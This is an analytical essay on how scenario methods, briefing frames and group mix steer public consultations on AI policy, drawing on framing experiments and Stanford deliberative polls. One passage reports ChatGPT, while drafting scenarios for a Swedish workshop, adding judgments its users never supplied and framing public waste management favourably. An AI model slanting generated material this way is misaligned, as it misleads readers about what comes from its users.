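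Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, reviews several experiments in which people made forecasts after reading or writing scenarios. On average, the forecasts of both experts and novices moved towards the content of the scenarios. Reading scenarios also generally made people more confident in their forecasts.

These experiments measured expectations, so any effect on policy preferences is an inference. If the stories made Ana raise her estimate of the chance of fast progress from 50% to 60%, and her estimate for strong rivalry stayed at 50%, the average for licensing would rise by only 0.4 points.

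A vivid story can influence a decision much more than a routine forecast. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* gives the example of a manufacturer that used AI to turn routine supply-chain forecasts into a detailed story about a year-long blockade. The story persuaded executives to invest in local suppliers. They may have been right, but a similar story about a different disaster might have led them to spend the money elsewhere.

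### Experiments on how people choose drivers

Crawford ran a series of experiments at the University of Strathclyde's business school on how background information affects three stages of scenario planning: listing drivers, linking them by cause and effect, and rating them. Most participants were business students in Scotland or the United Arab Emirates, and many worked in the oil and gas industry. They read a short description of an organisation and its goals for the next five years. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the organisation faced serious threats, and the rest read that it faced few.

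In one experiment, 188 participants listed as many outside forces as they could that might affect the organisation. The two versions made no reliable difference overall. However, they had opposite effects on the half who worked alone and the half who expected to discuss their lists with a group the next day.

| Participants | Organisation | High-threat version | Low-threat version |
|---|---|---|---|
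| Working alone | Local zoo | 8.4 forces | 11.8 forces |
| Expecting a group discussion | Sweet manufacturer | 13.4 forces | 10.7 forces |

Crawford attributes the reversal to people expecting to have to defend their ideas. The two halves of the sample also read about different organisations, which could explain it too. The result needs replicating because the effect appeared only after Crawford divided the sample.

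The kinds of forces differed too. Among those who read about the zoo, people in the high-threat group tended to mention resources and technology, and people in the low-threat group tended to mention the environment, politics and energy. About 38% of the topics came up in both groups. Only drivers on the list can become axes, so a consultation's background briefing could affect the axes even if participants choose them freely.

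At a later stage, planners choose the axes by rating clusters of related drivers for impact and predictability. Crawford asked people to place ten clusters on a blank chart with these two scales. This time the threat level made no significant difference in either experiment. The high-threat and low-threat groups had 15 and 18 people in the first experiment, and 19 and 14 in the second. With groups this small, the test would reliably detect a difference in a cluster's ratings only if it were about one standard deviation or more. The AI texts all changed views on regulation by far less than that, so the experiments could easily have missed effects as small as theirs.

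Even small differences in ratings could change the axes, because planners only consider clusters in one corner of the chart, where impact is high and predictability is low. In the first experiment, the high-threat group rated the predictability of the economics cluster at 45 out of 100 on average, and the low-threat group rated it at 52. The gap may be chance, but the corner ends at 50, so economics was a candidate for an axis only in the high-threat group. Based on average ratings, the corner contained resources, economics and politics for the high-threat group. For the low-threat group, it contained politics, a miscellaneous cluster and religion, which was just inside the line.

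Crawford also found that people tend to rate most clusters as both important and predictable, which removes many of them from consideration. In the first experiment, only about 27% of placements were in the corner that planners take the axes from. With ten clusters, that leaves about three candidates and three possible pairs, so the ratings determine the final set far more than the vote does.

A facilitator can change those ratings. Crawford describes teaching sessions in which students first classed most drivers as predictable, then reclassified many as uncertain after an instructor questioned what they really knew. This is probably good teaching, but an instructor who questions the predictability of AI progress more closely than that of unemployment makes AI progress more likely to become an axis.

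One of Crawford's results suggests a partial remedy. When participants worked out how drivers cause one another, the threat level affected their answers if their list of drivers came from people who had read the same version. The effect was weaker or absent when the list mixed ideas from people who had read both versions. A ministry could collect drivers from groups with rival briefings and combine them before anybody selects the axes. Crawford's experiments were about universities, zoos and sweets and did not measure support for a policy, so any effect on judgments about AI is a guess.

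### Grids, frames and the right to choose

*Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) contrasts two ways planners interpret a scenario matrix, as a grid or as frames. Planners who see a grid treat each axis as a scale and the four stories as positions on a map of what could happen. Those who see frames treat each story as a different way of looking at the problem, without claiming that the four cover all the possibilities.

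The difference affects how a minister should interpret a consultation. If the axes of a grid cover the main uncertainties, it makes sense to report that a policy is popular in three of the four futures, or to calculate an average. If the stories are frames, such figures mean very little, and the useful results are the reasons participants gave and any concern that came up in only one story. It would then be wrong to publish Ana's averages, but her reason for supporting public access would still count.

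Professionals disagree about how to use scenario axes even when they work together. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (van 't Klooster and van Asselt, 2006) reports on two years of observing futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The futurists used the axes in three different ways at once, which the researchers call a backbone, a building scaffold and a foundation, although theorists had suggested that choosing axes would bring people's differing views of the future together. Members of the public who receive only the finished stories are even less likely to agree on what the boxes formed by the axes represent.

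The UK worksheet lets participants vote on the axes instead of accepting someone else's, so the scenarios reflect what the people in the room consider important. This partly answers the objection, and a ministry that can afford workshops should let participants choose. But a vote discards the minority's concerns. If 12 people vote for the speed of progress, 10 for rivalry between states and 8 for the strength of institutions, the last group will spend the afternoon discussing scenarios that leave out its main concern.

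Voting is also impractical for an online questionnaire with 10,000 respondents, most of whom will spend only a few minutes on it, so somebody has to choose the axes beforehand. The ministry could ask a smaller random sample to choose them, but it would still need to publish all the candidates and the votes for each, so that readers could see whether the winning pair had a clear lead or won by a single vote.

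### Who chooses when a language model writes the set

Language models have made sets of scenarios much quicker to produce. In a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight specialists, reported by UNSW BusinessThink, 63% said they used AI to develop scenarios. Whether this lets the model influence the choice of the two uncertainties depends on the stage at which people hand the work to it.

OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, from December 2023, is the most automatic of the published methods. Two staff members needed scenarios for strategy meetings and had minutes for work that normally takes weeks. They described their organisation and its surroundings to a chatbot, asked it to list the changes that could disrupt their objectives, and later told it to combine these changes into "four contrasting, coherent story-scenarios". None of the seven prompts mentions axes, so the differences between the four stories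 come from the model unless the user objects.

The prompts ask for the most "surprising and impactful" changes, not the most uncertain ones. If a consultation on AI used the same wording, it would probably produce dramatic futures and leave out a slow, unremarkable decline in the quality of public services. The two staff members recommend the method for informal discussions among colleagues who know that the stories are fictional, and warn that the results would need thorough review before official publication.

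The choice of uncertainties is easier to see when users prompt the model in stages. UNSW BusinessThink describes an approach in which the model identifies trends, then uncertainties, and then writes the scenarios. The model may still suggest the axes, but the user can reject them before reading any stories. With a single prompt, the user has to infer the axes from four finished stories.

At the other extreme, managers choose the uncertainties and the model helps with research and writing. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe this accelerated version of the University of Oxford's approach in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. It starts with the "ghost scenario", the often unstated assumptions that a company's leaders hold about the future. The new scenarios challenge a few of those assumptions.

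At the Finnish food company Fazer, interviews with senior managers produced 15 assumptions, which the scenario planners and management team narrowed to three or four. At Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, the strategy director selected two and senior management approved them. One was whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and the other was how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. An LLM then turned the ghost scenario and three alternatives into stories about British life in 2040.

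Those axes suit a company that sells income protection insurance, but they would be a poor choice for a consultation on AI safety because neither concerns accidents, misuse or human control. The Oxford approach deliberately fits scenarios to their users, who at Unum were the executives making the decisions. In a public consultation, the public answers the questions but ministers make the decisions, so if ministers' assumptions define the axes, the public will be discussing ministers' worries.

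A model still has some influence when a team uses it only for the writing. Fazer's staff asked an LLM to make a description "more captivating" and to give arguments for and against its plausibility. Unum's team had AI turn its stories into three-minute videos, and Ramirez and colleagues report that these helped executives understand the scenarios. They do not report testing whether the videos also made those futures seem more likely, as the research on imagination suggests they might.

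*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop for the Swedish city of Borås that fell between these methods. Ten managers from the municipal energy and environment company worked on the future of recycling. Instead of two axes, they had seven themes, five with two possible directions and two with three, which allows 288 combinations (2⁵ × 3²). Each of two groups chose one direction per theme, and the facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT while the managers attended a presentation.

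| Method | Who chose how the futures differ | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | The model, subject to the user's feedback | Listed possible changes and wrote all four stories |
| Accelerated Oxford process | Senior managers | Helped with research and drafted the stories |
| Borås workshop | Participants, from seven themes prepared in advance | Drafted stories from the chosen directions |

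The Borås groups made the same choice on four of the seven themes and differed on how people sorted waste, who managed it and how much energy was available. The prompts also included statements from outside these themes. One future had a growing regional supply of materials, while the other had a growing global supply and rising demand for cheaper recycled materials. Even so, Persson and colleagues found the two stories somewhat similar in style, which did not surprise them given the overlap. A two-by-two matrix would have forced a stronger contrast, but the groups would have had to ignore five themes.

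ChatGPT also added judgments that the groups had not supplied. One group's list had the public sector managing most waste, and in the story this contributed to "more efficient and sustainable" management. The other group's list had producers and private companies managing most waste, and in that story the result was "a lack of coordination and efficiency". Neither list included the claim that public management works better. Other items, such as unstable energy prices in the second list, could explain the difference in tone, but a reader would still come away thinking that private management fails.

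Persson and colleagues report a related problem, in which ChatGPT presented trends as positive that some participants considered negative. The disagreement started a useful discussion, and the facilitators revised the stories. The participants could object because they had chosen the list of trends themselves. Someone who receives only the finished story would not know which parts came from the list and which from the model, so a consultation should print the list beside the story.

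## Whether group discussion cancels a frame

Someone who reads a slanted story alone may not notice what it leaves out. Experiments by political scientists suggest that group discussion helps counter the slant when some people in the group have heard a different version, but does little when everyone has read the same one. Organisers of workshops and citizens' assemblies often argue that somebody in the discussion will probably raise whatever the writer omitted, but these results suggest that is less likely when all the participants have read the same material.

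### Two articles about one bill

In early 2001 the US Senate was about to debate the McCain-Feingold bill, which would ban "soft money", the unlimited donations that companies, unions and individuals could make to political parties. For an experiment reported in *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) had 261 people, most of them students, read about the bill in what looked like an article from the *New York Times* website.

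The researchers wrote two versions of the article. Both described the bill the same way and reported that supporters wanted to limit special interests' influence while opponents feared for free speech. The versions differed in their headlines and in a quotation from a law professor, who put free speech first in one version and the fight against special interests first in the other. By most standards both articles were balanced, since each included both sides' main arguments.

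Some participants read an article and answered questions straight away. Others joined a discussion group, usually of four people, before answering. In the "unmixed" groups everyone had read the same version of the article, and in the "mixed" groups two members had read each version. Every member could give an opinion in turn, and then the group talked freely for up to six minutes without a facilitator. A control group of 49 people neither read an article nor joined a discussion.

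| Average support for the bill, from 1 to 7 | Free-speech article | Special-interests article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 4.53 | 5.28 | 0.75 |
| Unmixed groups | 4.57 | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| Mixed groups | 4.66 | 4.81 | 0.15 |

Without discussion, the choice of article changed support by 0.75 points, or about 0.45 standard deviations. Talking to people who had read the same article hardly reduced the gap. Druckman and Nelson had expected these groups to widen it, because like-minded people often push each other towards more extreme opinions, but they did not. The gap nearly closed only in the mixed groups.

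Among people who read alone, those with the special-interests article rated limiting special interests as more important (5.75 out of 7) than those with the free-speech article did (5.24). In the mixed groups, the two sets of readers gave almost equal ratings, 5.28 and 5.34. These ratings suggest that discussion can cancel a frame because group members who read the other article restore the weight of the consideration that the first article played down.

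The experiment was small, however. With 32 readers of each article in the mixed groups, chance could produce gaps of up to about 0.9 points, so the experiment may have missed a sizeable effect that remained after discussion. Chance could also easily produce the 0.52-point difference between the unmixed gap and the mixed gap. Druckman and Nelson did not test that difference. They concluded that mixed conversations eliminate the effect because they found a reliable gap between the two articles in unmixed groups and no reliable gap in mixed groups. The 64 people in mixed groups also provide less evidence than 64 people answering independently, because they sat in about 16 groups and members of a group influence each other.

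### Opposite wordings and rival arguments

Later experiments make the conclusion more credible. In *Political Preference Formation*, published in 2004, Druckman turned to equivalence frames, using the disease problem and others like it. Some participants read one wording of a problem and then the opposite wording. Others discussed the problem in groups where everyone had read the same wording, or in groups that mixed the two. Reading the opposite wording or talking in a mixed group greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it. Talking in a group with a single wording reduced it much less.

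This is the result one would expect if hearing the other wording cancels the frame. Someone who hears both wordings of the disease problem can check that they describe the same outcomes. Emphasis frames can't be checked this way because they raise different considerations. Free speech and limits on special interests are both real considerations, and a reader who hears about both must still decide how much each one counts.

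Dennis Chong and Druckman studied that harder case in 2007, with experiments on a plan to manage urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Beforehand, they had people rate the strength of the arguments. On urban growth, for example, people rated protecting open space as a strong argument for the plan and higher housing costs as a strong argument against it. They rated the claim that ordinary voters don't know enough to decide such questions as a weak argument against it.

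Participants then read different combinations of these arguments, and some saw one side more often than the other. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not remove it. An argument's strength mattered more than repetition, so repeating a weak frame did little to help it against a strong one. This fits Amsalem and Zoizner's pooled result for competing frames, which was small but not zero.

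A strong frame in this sense is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is a good argument. Differences in strength matter when a ministry asks a language model for a briefing and a counter-briefing. If the first describes a hospital shut down by an unapproved AI system and the second describes the paperwork burden on software firms, participants will read both frames but will probably be swayed more by the first. The ministry could detect this imbalance by having people rate both texts for persuasiveness before the consultation. It could also let organisations that oppose the policy write the second text.

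### Why a single briefing weakens the defence

Some simple arithmetic shows why the make-up of the group matters so much. Suppose an article changes each reader's support by *d* points, and a discussion then moves each person a fraction *w* of the way towards the group's average. If everyone has read the same article, the group's average has also changed by *d*. Nobody has anywhere to move, and each person ends at

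(1 − w) × d + w × d = d

however long the group talks. If half the group has read an article that pushes equally hard in the other direction, the average change is zero, and each person keeps only (1 − *w*) × *d*. The fall in the gap from 0.75 to 0.15 in Druckman and Nelson's experiment would correspond to *w* = 0.8, which means that people moved most of the way towards their group's average.

By the same arithmetic, a mixed group can reach agreement that still leans towards the stronger text. Discussion brings people together at the average of the views their reading gave them, which may not be the view they would have held without reading anything. In the experiment, people who read the free-speech article and did not discuss it had almost the same average support as the control group (4.53 against 4.52), so the special-interests article caused nearly all of the gap between the two sets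 of readers. Averaging would therefore put the mixed groups at about 4.9. Their actual average was 4.73, and the sample is too small to show whether mixed groups really end up closer to 4.9 or to the control group's 4.52.

Suppose the ministry consulting on AI approval seats its 150 discussion participants at 15 tables of ten and gives them all the same AI-generated briefing, which presents approval as a safety measure. No table then includes anyone who read a different framing. If the briefing raises support, it does so at all 15 tables, and the contractor may report that 15 separate groups reached the same conclusion. That agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the shared briefing could produce it as easily as shared judgment could.

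Participants do bring other sources of disagreement, since a random sample will include people who have different jobs and experiences and read different newspapers. Whether this is enough to cancel a frame depends on the topic. Druckman and Nelson suspect that their unmixed groups sometimes included one person whom the article had not influenced, and that this dissenter kept the group from becoming more extreme but did not cancel the frame. Few people have thought about AI licensing, so the briefing may be the only version of the issue that most participants have seen.

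Producing a separate text for each participant does not solve the problem by itself. If the model is told to explain why the government wants to prevent AI accidents, 150 participants can receive 150 differently worded briefings with the same emphasis. The participants would disagree about details and examples but still all start from accidents. A prompt that leaves the emphasis open might give some people a safety briefing and others an innovation briefing, but which tables had both would then depend on chance.

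The ministry could copy the experimenters by writing two briefings of similar strength and giving each one to half the people at every table. The experiments used six-minute discussions among students, which are a weak guide to how citizens would respond to a weekend of discussion. Longer discussion with experts on both sides might bring out rival considerations even at a table with only one briefing, but the experiments give no reason to rely on that.

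### Which participants are most affected

Expertise did not protect people from framing in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. The researchers tested participants' knowledge of politics and of campaign finance, and measured their "need to evaluate", the habit of forming opinions about most things. They then estimated how much the choice of article changed support among people who had read alone or talked in unmixed groups.

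| | Seldom forms opinions | Often forms opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge | 1.11 | −0.54 |
| More knowledge | 2.04 | 0.39 |

These figures are sums of the study's estimates, and each has a wide margin of error, but the pattern is still informative. People who habitually form opinions probably already had one about campaign finance and relied on it instead of the article. Knowledge had the opposite effect, perhaps because informed readers could more easily connect the article's emphasis to what they already knew.

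If that holds for AI, recruiting well-informed people would not protect a consultation from framing. People who know a lot about AI but have no settled opinion on licensing would be the most easily influenced, and a briefing that explains how AI works without presenting rival views might add to their number.

Ten days later, Druckman and Nelson questioned people from the no-discussion and unmixed groups again, and about half replied. Readers of the special-interests article still supported the bill more, by 5.35 to 4.94, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the effect had disappeared. It had probably shrunk, but the follow-up was too small to show that it had gone. The remaining gap of 0.41 points was more than half of the original one, and with 70 respondents chance could produce gaps of up to about 0.7.

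### What a group talks about

These experiments measured support for a policy, but a briefing can also change how people discuss it, for instance whether they look for solutions or complain about politicians. Kadlec and Friedman (2009), in *Beyond Debate*, studied this with eight focus groups on reforming Social Security, the American public pension system. They work at Public Agenda, a non-profit that produces discussion guides.

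Eight groups met in 2008. Four were a cross-section of residents of Englewood, New Jersey, and four consisted of students or young workers under 30. Half the groups in each set read two opposing arguments, much as a newspaper or television debate would present them. The other half read a short background text and three approaches to the problem, each with its trade-offs. The moderator did not know the hypothesis.

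Participants who had read the debate tended to talk about personal responsibility, government handouts and greed on Wall Street, and they often repeated their initial position. Those who had read the three approaches asked more questions, such as whether the problem came from the number of retired people or from the system's original design. They also suggested more remedies, including compulsory savings accounts that workers could not draw on early.

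This is weak evidence that the format caused the difference. Kadlec and Friedman call their results suggestive and describe the work as partly a validation study of an approach their organisation had developed over decades. When they interpreted the transcripts, they knew which material each group had read, and they do not report how often each kind of remark occurred.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. In a debate group, one woman wanted to combine the two choices and asked, "Why can't we have the best of both worlds?" In a group given three approaches, a man called all of them rigid and said that everyone would have to give a little. Kadlec and Friedman present her remark as reaching for an easy answer and his as facing up to hard choices. He did acknowledge a cost, but both speakers wanted a compromise, and a reader who did not know which material they had seen might have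 classified their remarks more similarly.

The study also cannot show which feature of the material changed the talk, because one kind had background information, a third option and explicit trade-offs, and the other had none of these. Nor did it measure whether either format moved participants towards a particular reform. It still offers a limited lesson for consultations on AI. If a ministry asks a model for "the arguments for and against licensing", it will get a debate, and its groups may spend their time defending sides. Asking for three or four approaches with their costs may produce a more exploratory discussion, but it also lets the model, or whoever writes the prompt, decide which approaches are on the list.

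### Frames that both sides share

A fair list of options can still rest on one view of the problem. *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes* (Barisione, 2012) describes a frame as the context of meaning in which organisers place an issue, including what the issue is about, what is at stake and which options count as legitimate. This context easily leads participants to a view of what caused the problem, who is responsible and what kind of remedy it needs. Barisione argues that such a frame can decide the outcome even when the procedure has no visible flaw, no participant notices it and no organiser intends a bias.

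One of his examples is a French citizens' conference on genetically modified crops. The organisers presented the issue in a way that led the discussion towards national competition. Participants could argue for or against the crops within that frame, but questions about what kind of agriculture the country wanted received less attention.

Barisione therefore distinguishes a counterargument, which gives a different answer to the same question, from a counter-frame, which changes the question. If a briefing treats AI licensing as a trade-off between safety and economic growth, the claim that licences would slow growth is a counterargument. Someone offering a counter-frame might ask who should control powerful AI systems, or whether the public gains enough from them to justify the risk or the subsidy. When half the people at a table have read the case for licensing and half the case against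 it, the group has both sides of the argument, but if both texts treat the issue as safety against growth, neither gives anyone a reason to ask who should control AI.

His main case is the 2007 deliberative poll *Tomorrow's Europe*, which brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels for two days. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% before the event to 42% after it. The share of factual questions about Europe that participants answered correctly rose from 39% to 55%. The organisers presented the result as citizens accepting the need for pension reform.

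Barisione offers two explanations for such a shift. People may have encountered better arguments, or the setting may have made a higher retirement age look like the responsible choice. He suggests that, even before anyone opened the briefing, the backing of European institutions implied that there was a problem to solve. The participants came from very different pension systems and must have disagreed about a great deal, but they shared the same materials and setting.

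He does not claim to have shown that the frame caused the shift, and says that only an experiment designed for the purpose could separate the two explanations. He read the materials and examined how the event was organised, which can reveal a frame but cannot measure its effect. This method also depends on the analyst's judgment. Any text selects some facts over others, so a critic who dislikes a result can always find a frame to blame.

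The method is still useful for inspecting generated material before anyone sees it. Barisione would have an analyst check the event's sponsor, location and expert speakers, then the title, the opening statements, the facts, the policy options and the arguments for and against each. In a consultation that uses an LLM, the prompt may fix several of these at once. An instruction to "write a briefing on how to regulate AI without harming innovation" sets the title, the problem and the standard for a good answer before the model selects any facts.

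Barisione proposes that organisers include real counter-frames and let participants reframe the issue during the discussion. Each table could, for example, spend its first half hour on what the ministry's question leaves out, then vote on whether to add another question. The organisers would have to be willing to report the answers to any added question. The experiments also suggest starting with a table of people who have read different briefings, because people who have all read the same one may struggle to name what is missing from it.

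## Deliberative polls on AI and the people who write their briefings

In a deliberative poll, every discussion group gets the same briefing, proposals, and arguments for and against each proposal. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several such polls on AI since 2023, mostly with technology companies as partners.

| Poll | Subject | Partners | Participants |
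|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, October 2023 | How chatbots should behave | Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
| Meta Community Forum, October 2024 | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user | Meta | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| National poll, October 2025 | Proposals in Colorado's AI Act | None named on the project page | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado |
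| Meta Community Forum, November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearable devices | Meta | 319 in the US and about 250 in India |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | AI agents | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | 503 in the US and India |

### Who paid, who wrote and who checked

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all with many users of its services, and YouGov recruited the participants. They spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals in small online groups led by an automated moderator. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the lab directed the design in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. The report's description of the design does not identify who drafted the proposals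 or the pros and cons.

The 2024 forum followed the same pattern with 19 proposals. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants received background materials and a list of costs and benefits before they discussed anything. (CDDRL is the Stanford research centre that houses the lab.)

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions vetted the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing for balance and accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public input on AI, was also a partner in the event, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

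The lab usually calls the companies partners or collaborators and does not break down who paid for what. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as four AI companies that have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. The companies had a commercial interest in the answers. An announcement on Stanford CDDRL's *Technology* page said the Industry-Wide Forum would "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want from AI agents.

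A company that wants to build a popular product has good reason to want honest answers, but less reason to ask whether people want the product at all. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions, "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both assume that agents will be used and have value. Barisione would use the term "counter-frame" for a question about whether companies should release agents yet.

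### Participants became more positive about AI

In its report on the November 2025 wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares ten national samples from three years of Meta forums. The table shows the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
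| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

These are changes among participants, without the control groups' changes subtracted. The share rose in all ten samples, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries if the samples were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall. They were not independent, because samples in the same forum used the same proposals and the same kind of briefing.

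In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said the shift in the 2023 results "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion". Participants in an earlier poll on using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole also became more supportive as they learned about the cases, according to an abstract on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

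Learning is one explanation, but there are at least two others. Participants may have tried the technology and found it useful, and people tend to think better of tools they find useful. In the 2023 US sample, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. The briefing may also have described more uses than most people would think of, which it could do even while listing equal numbers of pros and cons.

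Participants in the forums became more critical of AI on some questions and more favorable on others. In 2023, the share agreeing that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. After the 2024 forum, fewer participants agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents save companies time and resources.

Opinion in the United States changed more between forums than during them. Participants in 2025 were less positive after deliberating (47.2%) than the 2023 sample was before deliberating (49.8%). The lab's report says the American figure after deliberation fell by 9.7 points between 2023 and 2025, but the figures it gives, 54.4% and 47.2%, are 7.2 points apart.

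### What people decided about AI glasses

The wearables report gives results for individual proposals. Participants rated each one separately, so these results avoid the main problem with forced choices.

| Proposal (US participants) | Support before | Support after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer controls when the AI processes and captures anything | 72.5% | 85.5% | +0.65 |
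| The glasses decide what to capture but ask the wearer first | 41.3% | 46.0% | +0.04 (possibly chance) |
| The glasses always process and decide alone when to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | −0.76 |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | +1.30 |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | +0.20 (possibly chance) |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | −1.04 |

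Support for government rules rose by 7.3 points, although the average rating barely changed. Over the same period, the share of people who gave no opinion fell from 10.6% to 3.2%, so much of the apparent gain probably came from people who had no view beforehand and then formed one. The briefing may matter most for these people.

The three proposals about capturing images and sound would let the glasses decide, have them ask the wearer, or let the wearer decide. Participants worried about people who might not want to be recorded, but none of the proposals would give those people a say. Another author might have added a rule that glasses may not record identifiable strangers without their consent. The 85.5% who favoured the wearer's control were therefore not choosing between the wearer's control and the bystander's.

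A second pair of proposals got very different results, though the ideas were fairly similar. After deliberation, 67.9% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public "based on social norms and expectations", while 24.3% agreed that there should be no rules. The proposals differ because norms are a kind of rule, but neither would give a regulator or a company any power over the wearer, and a report that quoted only one would be misleading.

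The forum did include a test of framing. Participants rated the same capture proposals again, imagining a time ten years from now when many people wear AI glasses. Support for the wearer's control averaged 8.59 for the present and 8.50 for the future, and the lab concludes that the preference holds in both settings. The test is weak because the same people answered both versions, and some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Giving each version to a random half of the sample would have been a stricter test.

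### What a control group can show

Each of these polls needs some way to tell the effect of the event from everything else that happened between the two surveys. The lab's solution is a control group, which answers both surveys but does not take part. The 2023 forum had 1,108 controls and the 2024 forum had 1,033. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) gives the control group's main purpose as showing that any changes after deliberation "are a result of the deliberative event". The calculation is

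effect of the event = participants' change − controls' change

If support for a licensing rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 52% among controls, the event raised support by 10 points. Subtracting the controls' increase removes the effects of news stories and of answering the same survey twice, which would have affected both groups.

But the event consists of a briefing, some videos, several hours of discussion and the experts' answers, and the 10 points belong to all of them together. Steering, in this case, is the difference between two such effects:

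steering = effect with briefing A − effect with briefing B

Because only briefing A exists, no one can tell from the data whether an equally fair briefing B would also have raised support by 10 points, left it unchanged or lowered it. Adding more controls would make the estimate of briefing A's effect more precise, but it would not help estimate briefing B's.

Attendance also weakens the comparison between participants and the control group. In the United States in 2023, the organisers invited 968 people who had expressed interest, and 393 (41%) completed the forum. Of the 389 interested people in the control group, 61% completed the second survey. The lab can check whether the two groups started with similar opinions, and subtracting each group's starting point removes any difference between them that stays constant over time. Neither step helps if people who give up a weekend to talk about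 AI are easier, or harder, to persuade.

The October 2025 poll was much smaller, with 273 national controls and 67 in Colorado. If the lab compared only final answers, chance could produce gaps of up to about 9 points between the national groups and 18 points between the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's first and final answers is more precise, but a change among 52 Coloradans would still have to be large to distinguish it from chance.

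Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used a better design in a 2023 deliberative poll of more than 700 Californians on issues such as housing, climate change and education. Its *California Considers* describes two control groups, one of which received the video briefing. The gap between the two control groups shows the effect of the briefing alone, and the gap between the briefed controls and the participants shows what the rest of the event adds. If the briefing accounts for most of the change, its wording deserves much more attention than the moderation. A third control group with a rival video would begin to measure steering, at a fraction of the cost of a second event.

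Any slant in a briefing can also affect later work that uses the poll's results. *DeliberationBench* (2026), for instance, uses the American results from the 2023 forum in a benchmark for judging how chatbots influence their users.

### Three choices in the poll on Colorado's AI Act

The October 2025 poll was about a law, Colorado's AI Act, rather than a company's products. The state passed the Act in 2024 to regulate systems that help make important decisions about people. Under the Act, as Future of Privacy Forum (2024) summarises it, people could correct wrong personal data behind such a decision and appeal for human review if technically feasible. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers AI in the workplace,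 healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use these systems.

The first choice was which kind of AI to cover. The Act covers predictive systems, such as software that scores job applicants, and the poll followed it. Most of the polls on AI oversight described earlier asked about different dangers, including loss of control and bioweapons. A briefing on those dangers would probably have led participants to different priorities. Briefings on present-day harms also differ in the harms they list. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs Americans on a policy before asking their opinion, opened its August 2025 section on harms with "immediate concerns". Its examples were programs that had broken regulations without being told to, given incorrect information, made flawed decisions or treated some groups in a biased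 way. Bias was one of four examples there, whereas a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination was central to Colorado's Act.

Any author must also explain why people support or oppose the Act, and two accounts from Colorado's debate give very different reasons. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* describes companies using "hidden algorithms" to decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that critics have blamed the law for chilling growth in the AI sector, and mentions the software company Palantir's move from Denver to Miami.

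A briefing could look balanced with one of these under "pros" and the other under "cons", but the stronger argument would probably win, as in Chong and Druckman's experiments. Readers can easily picture losing a job to a faulty score, and few have a stake in where Palantir keeps its headquarters. An author who wanted to give the critics an equally strong case might have described a small clinic that drops a useful diagnostic tool because it cannot afford the paperwork.

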